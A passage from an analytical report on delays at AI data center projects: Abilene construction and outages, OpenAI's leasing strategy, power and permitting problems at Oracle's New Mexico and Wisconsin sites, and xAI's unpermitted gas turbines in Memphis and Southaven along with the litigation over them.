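| 3–4 | March 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| 5–6 | March 2025 | Mid-2026 | September 2026 | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| 7–8 | March 2025 | Mid-2026 | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The dates for buildings 3 and 4 are rough. Epoch AI's April 2026 overview counted them as operating, but Epoch later moved their start date to May because Oracle had said on April 22 that only 200 MW was running. Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reports that they were still not online in June. Their planned date comes from building permits.

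Crusoe has not publicly explained the delays, and late grid power does not seem to account for all of them. In January 2026 the larger substation was nearly finished, but buildings 5 to 8 had few or no chillers, which cool the water for the computers. Building 6 still had none in late March. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from the outside in March but did not start operating for at least another two months. They could have been waiting for power, chips or testing.

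These buildings were late only by Crusoe's own ambitious schedule. Even the last two took about 20 months from the start of construction, within the 12 to 24 months Rabobank gives for a typical data center. But Oracle and OpenAI had to plan chip deliveries and training runs around Crusoe's schedule.

Epoch AI's latest entry, from November 1, 2026, lists all eight buildings as operational, with 824 MW of IT power, about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle has confirmed only six of the buildings, with 618 MW. Its executive Clay Magouyrk told investors on September 10 that Oracle had delivered these to the customer, but he gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumed that building 8 would take seven months, as building 3 had from a similar stage of construction.

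Abilene and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, have similar facility power, but less of Abilene's goes to its computers. Abilene's 1.2 GW of facility power is about 1.46 times its IT power, while New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power. Part of the gap between Abilene's facility power and IT power is probably spare capacity, but the site also needs a lot of power for cooling, because Texas summers are hot and its closed water system uses more electricity than evaporative cooling would. Abilene still has about a quarter more computing capacity because Nvidia's Blackwell chips do more work per watt than Amazon's Trainium2.

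### Outages in the first winter

The Abilene campus had trouble with both power and cooling equipment and went offline for days at a time during its first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes a winter storm that disrupted liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for multiple days. Only two buildings were operating that winter, so "several" is probably an exaggeration.

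The public evidence for the outages comes mostly from unnamed sources, and neither account shows that the gas turbines or the grid connection caused the outages. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's approach was to "fail and iterate" and that it "has definitely not been cheap".

Outages like these can set a lab back as much as a late opening. During a training run, thousands of chips work on the same job, so a cooling failure in one part of the site can stop all of them. Engineers save copies of the model as it trains and can restart from the latest one, but they lose the days when the computers are off. Despite the problems, OpenAI trained a leading model, GPT-5.5, at Abilene, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026).

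### Why OpenAI dropped the expansion

OpenAI and Oracle had planned to lease more buildings beside the first eight, which would have taken the site to about 2.1 GW. On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that they had dropped the plan. Negotiations failed before they signed a lease for the expansion, so they broke no contract, and the original eight buildings were unaffected.

On March 9, Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". It said that two buildings were fully operational, that it was working closely with Crusoe, and that it had completed the leasing for its wider 4.5 GW commitment to OpenAI. But it did not say whether it still planned to lease the extra buildings in Abilene. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow replied that the expansion would not go ahead but the 4.5 GW agreement remained on track. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, then confirmed that the company had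 considered expanding the site but chose to put the capacity in other locations.

In a second post, Oracle denied that the planned capacity was delayed, which was also doubtful. Crusoe had promised all eight buildings by mid-2026, but by the end of March the last six were due by the end of the year, according to O'Brien. Oracle had a reason to be defensive, since shareholders were suing it over its disclosures about the data center program.

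The companies have not given a full reason for dropping the expansion. News reports offered three:

- **Late power.** The Information reported that the expansion would not have power for about a year and called this the "real reason" OpenAI walked away.
- **Financing.** Talks over how to pay for the project failed. Oracle reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt to fund its Stargate commitments, and was spending more cash than its business brought in.
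- **Newer chips.** Nvidia planned to ship its Rubin chips in the second half of 2026. By the time the new buildings had power, the Blackwell chips used in the rest of the campus would be a generation old.

The chip explanation is weak by itself. Rubin was a good reason not to order Blackwell chips for the new buildings, but OpenAI could have kept the buildings and filled them with Rubin chips, as Microsoft is expected to do. Newer chips matter more when power is also late, because a lab that cannot use a building for a year gains little by committing to it early if it can put the next generation of chips elsewhere.

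The power explanation has better evidence. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the two new buildings will open in September and November 2027, about a year and a half after OpenAI left. Crusoe is also building a power plant for them, which suggests that Lancium's existing grid connection could not also supply them. But most of OpenAI's other sites were not much quicker. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected the first buildings at two of them, both in Texas, in late 2026, and did not expect most of the sites to be complete until the end of 2028.

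Financing may explain why Microsoft accepted a site that OpenAI and Oracle did not. Microsoft would have to wait for the same power, but its finances are much stronger, and it has many other cloud customers who could use the buildings. Most likely, late power made the expansion less valuable, and Oracle's debts made it harder to hold the site while waiting.

Crusoe found a new tenant within weeks. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, partly to keep out AMD, a rival chipmaker. But on March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced that it would build the 900 MW project for Microsoft. Epoch AI projects that the two buildings will have 672 MW of IT power and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents. They would have 45% more computing capacity than OpenAI's eight buildings, with less power.

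### From trying to own data centers to leasing them

OpenAI originally wanted to own data centers. After the Stargate announcement in January 2025, its staff looked across the United States for sites that could each support between 800 MW and 1.2 GW, according to Tom's Hardware, citing The Information. They prioritized sites where large amounts of power would become available in 2026 and 2027. Executives also discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI.

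OpenAI gave up on this because borrowing was too expensive. Lenders offered much better terms when Oracle signed the lease. A developer uses the tenant's rent to repay its loans, so a lender wants a tenant that will almost certainly still be paying in 15 years. OpenAI was growing quickly but losing money, while Oracle had been large and profitable for decades. One extra percentage point of interest on loans the size of Abilene's would cost about $96 million a year.

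OpenAI still tried to get a site of its own, a 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas. It hoped this would be the first data center it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site. In autumn 2025 OpenAI's negotiators traveled to Japan several times to meet SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son. The two companies announced a compromise in January 2026. Each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company, which would build the campus to OpenAI's design and operate it.

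Under this arrangement OpenAI controls the layout of the computers, the cooling, the racks and the power equipment inside the site, so it can fit a building to the chips it plans to use without having to borrow the money to build it. But that control does not extend to when the utility delivers power.

OpenAI moved further toward renting in early 2026. The Information reported that it had decided to rent more servers from large cloud companies instead of building its own data centers. It also reported that OpenAI had reorganized its computing staff to match, with separate groups for technical design, deals with cloud and chip companies, and oversight of the sites it used. By June, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described the pivot from building to renting as complete.

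OpenAI denied that its strategy had changed. In its April 2026 statement, it argued that no company could build this much infrastructure alone, and that partners helped it move faster, reduce construction risk and stay flexible as technology changed. It said that getting capacity on time mattered more than how it financed the sites or structured the partnerships.

Abilene partly supports this argument. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there within about seven months of the first building's opening, and did not have to raise the $31.2 billion the campus cost. It could also decline the expansion without being left with land or half-finished buildings. But using partners did not prevent delays or outages. OpenAI's statement also said it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, where "securing" means signing agreements. A week earlier, Oracle had said 200 MW was running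 in Abilene, the only Stargate site then open.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced its largest lease, a 20-year agreement for about 8 GW of IT power in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy will carry the cost of unfinished or idle buildings if the power is late.

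That protection could be valuable. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, mostly from AEP's existing equipment, but the rest will need new power plants and transmission lines. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in 145 billion lower* (2026) puts the planned gas generation at about 9.2 GW.

OpenAI again needed another company's credit to get these terms. Nvidia is providing financial support for the land, power and buildings behind the first 4.25 GW, and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant takes the site (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). If SB Energy had to sell the campus, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion to cover any fall in the campus's value. Nvidia has a strong interest in the deal because the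 campus will use only its chips.

OpenAI has also begun to move back toward building its own sites. In July 2026, it announced Project Camellia, a campus in Georgia that it is designing and developing itself (*Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, 2026). It is contracting directly with the utility, Georgia Power, for 3.2 GW, and the agreement lasts 25 years, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). OpenAI would thus make the kind of long commitment to a utility that Amazon made for Anthropic in Indiana.

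It is too early to call this project a return to ownership, because when OpenAI announced it, the company had not settled the financing or operating model or chosen a development partner. OpenAI could still sell the buildings to an investor and lease them back. Katti estimated the cost at more than $30 billion, so OpenAI will again have to persuade lenders to finance a site on its own credit or find a partner with stronger credit. The project also needs local approval, and the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* reports that county commissioners postponed their vote on the site plan until November 17.

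## New Mexico, Wisconsin and Georgia: sites whose power is late

OpenAI and Oracle could drop the Abilene expansion because they had not signed a lease for it. Oracle has much less freedom to withdraw from Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where it is the main tenant and will run computers for OpenAI. Construction is under way, but in October 2026 the site's power plant still lacked both an air permit and a gas supply. Two other campuses planned for OpenAI, in Wisconsin and Georgia, depend on the public grid, and state regulators have delayed both.

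### Fuel cells in place of turbines

Project Jupiter is the larger of Oracle's two late sites. Its developers, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings on 1,400 acres, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the campus would be complete at the end of 2028 with about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, four and a half times the capacity of OpenAI's eight buildings in Abilene.

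The developers planned from the start to power the site without waiting for a large grid connection. Their first design used gas turbines and diesel generators. In April 2026 Oracle and Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the company behind the power plant, replaced these with Bloom Energy fuel cells. Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026) gives lower emissions and water use as the reasons. Public pressure also played a part, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian-language article based on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

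The design calls for up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Epoch AI estimated the site's facility power at 2.2 GW, which would leave about 10% of the cells to cover repairs and breakdowns. That is far below the spare capacity Rabobank assumes for off-grid sites, but a fuel cell plant has many small units, so it loses little output when one fails.

The new design still needed a large gas supply and an updated air permit application, which did not open for public comment until June.

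### The pipeline

The gas is supposed to arrive through the Green Chile pipeline, a branch of about 27 km that Transwestern, a unit of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, wants to build. It would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day. The fuel cells would have to turn about 48% of that gas's energy into electricity to produce 2.45 GW, which is close to the efficiency such cells achieve. The campus therefore needs nearly all of the pipeline's capacity.

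The route crosses state trust land, and New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused it in March 2026 and again in July. D'Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, reports that she cited environmental concerns and minimal revenue for the trust. On August 14, one day before the pipeline's target date, Transwestern told federal regulators that the pipeline would instead enter service on February 1, 2027.

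That date also depends on FERC, the federal energy regulator. Transwestern had applied under a fast procedure that lets a company build after 60 days' notice if nobody objects. Objections were filed, and the period for settling them ended on May 13. SemiAnalysis expected the full review that followed to take 18 to 24 months. Counted from May, approval would come between November 2027 and May 2028, well after Transwestern's new date, and construction could start only after that.

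FERC has moved faster than this estimate implies, issuing an environmental assessment by early October. But New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the federal review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). The state's lawyers argue that FERC should also have examined the data center's use of the pipeline. If FERC has to redo part of the assessment, or a court later orders it to, February becomes very unlikely.

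SemiAnalysis also looked at three ways around these obstacles and found none that would power the full campus:

- **Avoid federal review.** A federal law exempts some pipelines that operate within one state. FERC asked in June whether this one qualified, and Transwestern conceded that it did not.
- **Go around the state land.** A landowner on one alternative route refused permission. Another route had no survey, cost estimate or environmental study.
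- **Bring the gas by truck.** SemiAnalysis thought this could support 100 to 200 MW at best. The largest known American project of the kind supplied 135 MW.

Oracle kept a data center site outside Salt Lake City going for more than a year with compressed gas delivered by truck, and it now uses trucks to supply early work at an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Stan (2026), in *Oracle moves gas by trucks*, reports that Oracle is considering the same for Project Jupiter. Gas delivered by truck costs about four times its price at a major hub.

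A large trailer holds enough gas to produce 100 MW for about 40 minutes, so supplying 100 MW all day would take 36 trailers. SemiAnalysis earlier estimated 55. Supplying all 2.45 GW would take roughly 900 to 1,350 trailers a day, too many for trucks to replace the pipeline. Trucks could let Oracle test equipment and open a small first phase, but each of the four buildings will need around 600 MW, so even 200 MW would run only a third of one building.

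### The air permit

To run, the fuel cells need both a pipeline and the New Mexico Environment Department's approval of their emissions. The state supreme court had put the application on hold but lifted that order in mid-September, according to Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). Emails between the department and the project's staff then became public, describing independent modeling that predicted more pollution than the developers had predicted.

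Oracle responded within days with a revised design. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* puts the reduction in greenhouse gases at more than 3 million tons a year. The change makes approval easier to defend, but it also gives officials, who had been due to decide in November, new figures to check late in the process. By October 30 neither the department nor the hearing officer would say officially whether a November decision was still possible, and Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called that timetable unrealistic.

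On October 27, Doña Ana County's commissioners agreed to notify the developers of a potential breach of their bond agreement with the county (Searchlight New Mexico, *Commissioners to notify Project Jupiter developers of potential breach of bond agreement*, 2026). The dispute doesn't directly affect the gas supply, but the developers now have another public body to satisfy.

### Oracle's force majeure notice

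In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from an obligation that an event outside its control prevents it from meeting. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, Oracle wanted to be able to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 target date and was not trying to leave the project. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* describes these payments as rent.

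The effect of the notice depends on the wording of the lease, which is private. In general, such a notice can affect three parts of a lease.

The notice probably changes nothing yet, because the campus is not due to open until 2028, but it records Oracle's claim in advance. If the buildings are ready in 2028 but have no power, Oracle can argue that its rent should not start until the power arrives. That argument may fail, because many leases exclude rent from force majeure, so the tenant has to pay even when events make payment difficult.

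A successful claim usually extends a deadline by the length of the event. Contracts often require a company to give notice soon after it learns of the problem, and if it waits, it can lose the right to claim. This may explain why Oracle acted more than a year before the deadline. Oracle would normally also have to show that it tried to limit the delay, which is another reason to consider trucks seriously.

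Force majeure normally suspends obligations without ending the contract. Some contracts let either side leave if the event continues past a final date, but neither Oracle nor the developer has said whether this lease does. The clause can even make leaving harder, because if the event also extends the developer's deadline, the tenant has to wait longer before it can treat the developer as in default.

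Tenants don't usually send this kind of notice. More often the developer does, because it has promised to deliver a powered building by a certain date and wants more time. If Jupiter's developer had carried the whole risk of late power, Oracle would have had little need for protection, since it would owe no rent until the power arrived. The notice suggests that at least some of the rent could start before then. Oracle has also taken on part of the job of getting power. It ordered the fuel cells, and in May it told FERC that "time is of the essence" for the pipeline.

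The developer could also dispute the claim. Although a state's refusal of a pipeline route looks like an event outside Oracle's control, Oracle chose a power plant that needed a new pipeline, and the first refusal came before Oracle switched to fuel cells.

If Oracle withholds rent, the developer and its lenders will bear the cost of the idle buildings. Blue Owl, the investment firm that also helped fund Abilene, owns the company that received the notice. Blue Owl said the notice "does not change the financial commitments to this multi-year project". That is reassuring for lenders, but it leaves open when the payments begin.

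Oracle has good reason to protect its cash. It spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in the quarter it reported in September, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative $5 billion. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Barron's that such problems would hurt Oracle more than they would richer cloud companies. Oracle's shares fell more than 3% after the news.

Oracle told CNBC that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule." This could be true, because if gas arrives in February 2027, Oracle will still have most of a year to install and test equipment before 2028. But that requires FERC's approval, a usable route and an air permit within a few months, and in July SemiAnalysis expected the gas problem to delay the project by one or two years. Oracle gave a similar assurance about Abilene, where the dates slipped. The notice is better evidence of what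 Oracle thinks could happen than its public statement is.

### Port Washington, Wisconsin: waiting for permission to build the connection

Oracle's other late site is Lighthouse, a campus that the developer Vantage is building in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee. It will have 902 MW of IT power and 1.3 GW of facility power, and is planned to open in the second half of 2027. The data firm Aterio concluded that the campus will probably miss that date, according to a report from The Register relayed in ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026).

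The campus needs new substations and power lines from American Transmission Company, which owns transmission lines in the upper Midwest. The company cannot start building them until the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin approves. The commission accepted the company's application as complete but later withdrew that decision. The company filed again in September 2026, and the review had to start over.

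| Aterio's scenario | First power | Full power |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| More realistic | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Slow review | June 2028 | April 2029 |

In each scenario, full power comes ten months after first power, so the regulator's decision moves both dates by the same amount, up to eight months. Even the middle scenario may be optimistic. It allows 15 months from the new filing to first power, including the review, while American Transmission Company generally allows at least 18 months for line work alone. The company may have shortened the line work by finishing designs or ordering equipment early.

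After first power, Oracle would still have to connect and test its systems before the whole campus could run. Aterio expects most of the growth in load to begin in the first quarter of 2028, which would leave Oracle very little time before it owes the capacity to its customer.

Port Washington's problem is narrower than Jupiter's, because it can connect to an established utility system and needs only one main approval. But Oracle has fewer ways to speed up the connection. It can truck gas to New Mexico, but no tenant can build a public transmission line without the commission's consent.

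### Georgia: a delay of days, so far

At Project Camellia in Georgia, OpenAI has no landlord and will buy power directly from the utility, Georgia Power. Their agreement was to take effect on August 14, 2026. The day before, Georgia Power voluntarily postponed it by 12 days after state regulators signaled that they would object, according to Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*. The new deadline was August 26, whereas a formal objection would have caused a 30-day delay.

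Twelve days hardly matter for a campus that will take years to build, but the episode is a sign that a signed power contract is provisional until the regulator accepts it. Skibell reports that the campus would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta, so the commission has strong reasons to examine the terms closely.

OpenAI and whatever partner it finds would bear the cost of any long delay, because OpenAI has no rent to withhold. But the project is early enough that OpenAI can still postpone chip purchases and most of the construction.

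| Site | Capacity | Promised date | Cause of delay | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW of fuel cells | Gas in August 2026, opening in 2028 | State refused the pipeline route; air permit still under review | Pipeline due February 2027; November permit decision in doubt |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW facility power, 902 MW IT power | Second half of 2027 | State had not approved the grid equipment | New application filed in September 2026; first power more likely in December 2027 |
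| Project Camellia, Georgia | 3.2 GW power contract | Contract in effect on August 14, 2026 | Regulators' concerns about the contract | Review deadline moved to August 26; county vote postponed to November 17 |

### Late buildings with power available

Some reported delays have causes other than power. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Oracle would finish some of OpenAI's data centers in 2028 instead of 2027 because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle denied this. According to The American Bazaar, the company told CNBC that it had agreed on the dates with OpenAI after signing the contract, and that no site needed to meet its commitments was late. Both accounts could be partly right if Oracle and OpenAI had agreed to later dates than Bloomberg's sources first expected.

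CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, is a clearer case of construction delay. In November 2025 the neocloud lowered its revenue forecast because a developer had fallen behind on a data center. The Wall Street Journal later identified the site as Denton, where the developer, Core Scientific, was preparing buildings for computers that OpenAI would use. The site already had a substantial grid connection because Core Scientific had mined bitcoin there. Heavy rain held up the concrete work by about two months, and design changes added to the delay. CoreWeave's customer agreed to take the capacity later and extend the contract, which preserved the contract's total value.

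A tenant needs to know the cause of a delay because it determines which remedies will work. At Denton, more workers or a second contractor might have helped, but trucking in gas would not have. Extra workers or contractors would do nothing for Port Washington's grid connection.

### What a tenant can do when power is late

The simplest option is to wait. This makes sense if the delay is short and the tenant has not yet paid for chips, because the tenant can order a newer generation once the delivery date is firm. Waiting costs much more after the chips have arrived, and a force majeure claim against the landlord does not reduce what the tenant owes the chip supplier.

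Taking partial power is often better than waiting for all of it. At Port Washington, Oracle could begin using some of the campus ten months before the full connection is ready. At Jupiter, 100 MW generated from trucked gas would run only 4% of the planned capacity, but it would let engineers find faults in the cooling and networks early. The tenant should first check whether accepting a few megawatts counts as delivery under the lease, because full rent could then start while most of the building has no power.

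A tenant can also send its chips to another site, which is fairly easy before installation if the other building has spare power and the right cooling. Oracle is well placed to do this because Epoch AI expects it to own the hardware at five of the seven original Stargate sites. But it may not have enough room elsewhere, since Jupiter alone is meant to hold more than four times as much computing capacity as Abilene, and most of Oracle's other Stargate sites are also unfinished. Moving the chips may not help OpenAI either, because Oracle has other customers who could use hardware that OpenAI's buildings cannot yet power. ServerNews reports a $7 billion deal for the Chinese company Tencent to rent about 100,000 AI chips from Oracle.

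OpenAI's own remedy is to buy cloud capacity elsewhere, which it can do quickly only if a seller already has chips running. If OpenAI signs a multi-year contract to cover a nine-month delay, it could be paying for both the replacement and the original capacity after the late site opens.

Leaving is cheapest before the contract takes effect, as OpenAI and Oracle found in Abilene. After that, the tenant needs a termination right, a replacement the landlord will accept, or enough money to settle. Oracle would probably struggle to find another company to take over 2.45 GW at Jupiter while the gas supply is uncertain, since any replacement would lack the same pipeline and permit.

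## Memphis: xAI builds its own site, then rents it out

xAI, the AI lab that Elon Musk founded in 2023, owns its main data centers. Colossus 1 is a converted factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 has buildings in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. xAI had no landlord and did not wait for a full grid connection. It opened both sites quickly with gas turbines, many of which it ran without air permits. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now runs the sites. Since May it has rented a growing share of them to Anthropic, which competes with xAI's Grok models.

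### What the 122 days cover

xAI brought the first cluster at Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June 2026. The prospectus compares this with about two years for a 100 MW data center on an undeveloped site. The comparison flatters xAI, because Colossus 1 reused the shell of an existing factory. The building already had a roof, road access and some grid power, so xAI could start installing equipment almost at once.

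The 122 days also leave out some early work. An unsigned wiki page, *Primary documents*, dates xAI's choice of the vacant Electrolux appliance plant to March 2024. In early September Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips was online after 122 days of work, which puts the start in early May. The wiki page says the site was running by July, when xAI had probably switched on only part of the cluster. The site did not get its permanent power supply until long after either date.

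Even counted from March, six months is very fast. The first buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene took about 16 months.

The 91-day figure for Colossus 2 probably leaves out more of the work. Memphis's chamber of commerce announced the site in March 2025, but xAI did not start installing turbines in Southaven until August. Either the first cluster ran on another power source, or the 91 days began months after the announcement.

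### Adding power in stages

The factory's grid supply was about 8 MW at first, and the city's utility raised it to about 50 MW in August 2024, which was still far too little for a large cluster. Colossus 1 later had more than 300 MW for about 220,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the first 100,000 chips would have needed about 140 MW, nearly three times the upgraded grid supply.

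xAI made up the difference with mobile gas turbines. These arrive on trailers and need little more than a gas line and a connection to the site's electrical equipment. A company that rents existing units also avoids the manufacturers' queues.

Batteries helped keep the supply steady. During training, thousands of chips start and pause their calculations together, so demand can swing by many megawatts faster than a turbine can respond. Tesla's Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, can absorb these swings and cover the gap if a turbine fails. SpaceX lists a gigawatt-scale Megapack installation among its 2026 achievements.

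Colossus 1 got its larger grid supply last, when a new 150 MW substation started operating in spring 2025, about eight months after the first cluster opened.

| Date | Site | Power | Chips installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | Colossus 1 | About 50 MW from the grid, plus mobile turbines | 100,000 |
| April–May 2025 | Colossus 1 | 35 turbines on site, then a 150 MW substation | About 200,000 |
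| December 2025 | Colossus 2 | 27 turbines in Southaven | No firm count |
| March 2026 | Both | Grid, turbines and batteries | Enough to draw 1.0 GW |
| May 2026 | Colossus 1 | More than 300 MW | More than 220,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 57 turbines in Southaven | At least 100,000, the share rented to Anthropic |

The March 2026 figure is what SpaceX calls "nameplate compute draw", which is the number of chips installed multiplied by the power each can use. This may be more power than the site could supply. The figure leaves out cooling and electrical losses.

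The 1.0 GW figure also casts doubt on Musk's claim that Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt in January 2026, because it covers both sites and Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 MW of it. That leaves roughly 700 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 in March, or 800 to 900 MW with cooling and losses. New Carlisle had 910 MW of IT power that month, so it was probably the first single site to reach a gigawatt.

xAI has not outgrown its turbines. SpaceX told investors that it still relies "significantly on natural gas and gas turbine technology", and it plans another 400 MW of computing at Colossus 2.

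### Turbines without permits in Memphis

Residents noticed the turbines before any regulator had issued a permit for them. In August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department told the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents the project's opponents, that it had no permits on file for the site. The center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, is partisan, but it gives dates and describes photographs that others can check.

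xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. Aerial photographs in April showed 35. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 giving off heat.

The county said temporary turbines did not need permits. The law center argued that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, has no such exemption for turbines of this size. In June 2025 the center warned xAI that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, would sue. xAI then removed the turbines its application did not cover, although the new substation had also made them less necessary. The county approved the other 15 on July 2. Opponents appealed, and in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot.

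Running the turbines early may have saved xAI only a few months. The county took about half a year to approve xAI's permit application. If xAI had applied in March 2024, when it chose the factory, it might have had a permit around September, when the first cluster opened. But the county permitted only 15 turbines, fewer than half of those xAI had installed, and a public fight before the cluster opened could have slowed the review.

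### The same dispute in Southaven

In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven. It installed 27 turbines there between August and December without an air permit, according to the NAACP's complaint. By June 2026 the site had 57 turbines, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

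xAI's defense depends on treating the turbines as mobile. Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year. The plaintiffs reply that a turbine on a trailer is still stationary if it stays in one place while it runs. Federal law supports them, because it defines a stationary turbine as one that is not self-propelled or meant to move while working, as DeSoto County News reports. The usual exceptions are for much smaller machines, such as a diesel generator towed behind a car.

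The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) strengthened the plaintiffs' case in January 2026, when it revised its turbine standards and stated that even portable or temporary units need permits. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the agency found xAI in violation of federal law. That probably overstates the EPA's action, because the law center describes only the general rule, though it would have good reason to cite a finding against xAI.

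Five days after the EPA's revision, xAI applied to run 41 turbines in Southaven. Mississippi's environmental regulator approved them eight weeks later, on March 10, but the permit covers at most 41 of the 57 turbines. The NAACP (2026) objected that the decisive hearing took place on an election day, nearly three hours from the affected neighborhoods. Opponents have appealed the permit, arguing that it relies on faulty data and understates the pollution.

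Neighbors complain most directly about noise, and in a separate class action they describe lost sleep and falling property values. In its air pollution lawsuit, the NAACP alleges that the first 27 turbines are probably the Memphis area's largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and irritate the lungs. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation that emissions exceed 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. No court has tested these figures. Actual emissions may be lower, because lawsuits of this kind often rely on what equipment could emit if it ran all year.

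The state and federal governments took xAI's side. Mississippi argues that the lawsuit threatens its power to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. The governor, Tate Reeves, wrote of "vital state and national interests". The Justice Department also intervened for the company.

### Where the case stands

The NAACP sued xAI in federal court on April 14, 2026, and on May 6 asked for a preliminary injunction that would shut down the turbines before a trial. In October the judge denied the federal government's request to dismiss the case, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

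On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. Her main reasons, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), were that the NAACP had the right to sue, that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, and that Congress could constitutionally let private groups enforce the Clean Air Act. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military relies on Grok to select targets.

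In the ruling, Brown rejected the argument that the turbines are mobile, which was central to xAI's defense. The ruling did not require any turbine to stop, and Brown has not found that xAI broke the law.

That could disrupt SpaceX's plans well beyond Southaven. The Decoder reports that the company intends to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion of mobile ones. A mobile turbine is still quick to deliver, but it loses much of its advantage if it needs the same permit as a permanent one.

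Fines alone would not change the economics much. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). Even if the court counted each of the original 27 turbines separately, the fines would total about $3.4 million a day, compared with the roughly $41 million a day Anthropic owed in rent under the first terms. An injunction is the greater threat, and SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

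### Anthropic becomes a tenant

SpaceX and Anthropic announced their first deal on May 6, the day the NAACP asked for the injunction. Anthropic was badly short of computing capacity. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at a pace that would multiply them 80-fold in a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had frustrated customers by limiting how much they could use its models.

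The deal gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1 within a month, sooner than a new building or grid connection could have helped. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose SpaceX over neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius because SpaceX could offer a larger block of chips, power and facilities in one place.

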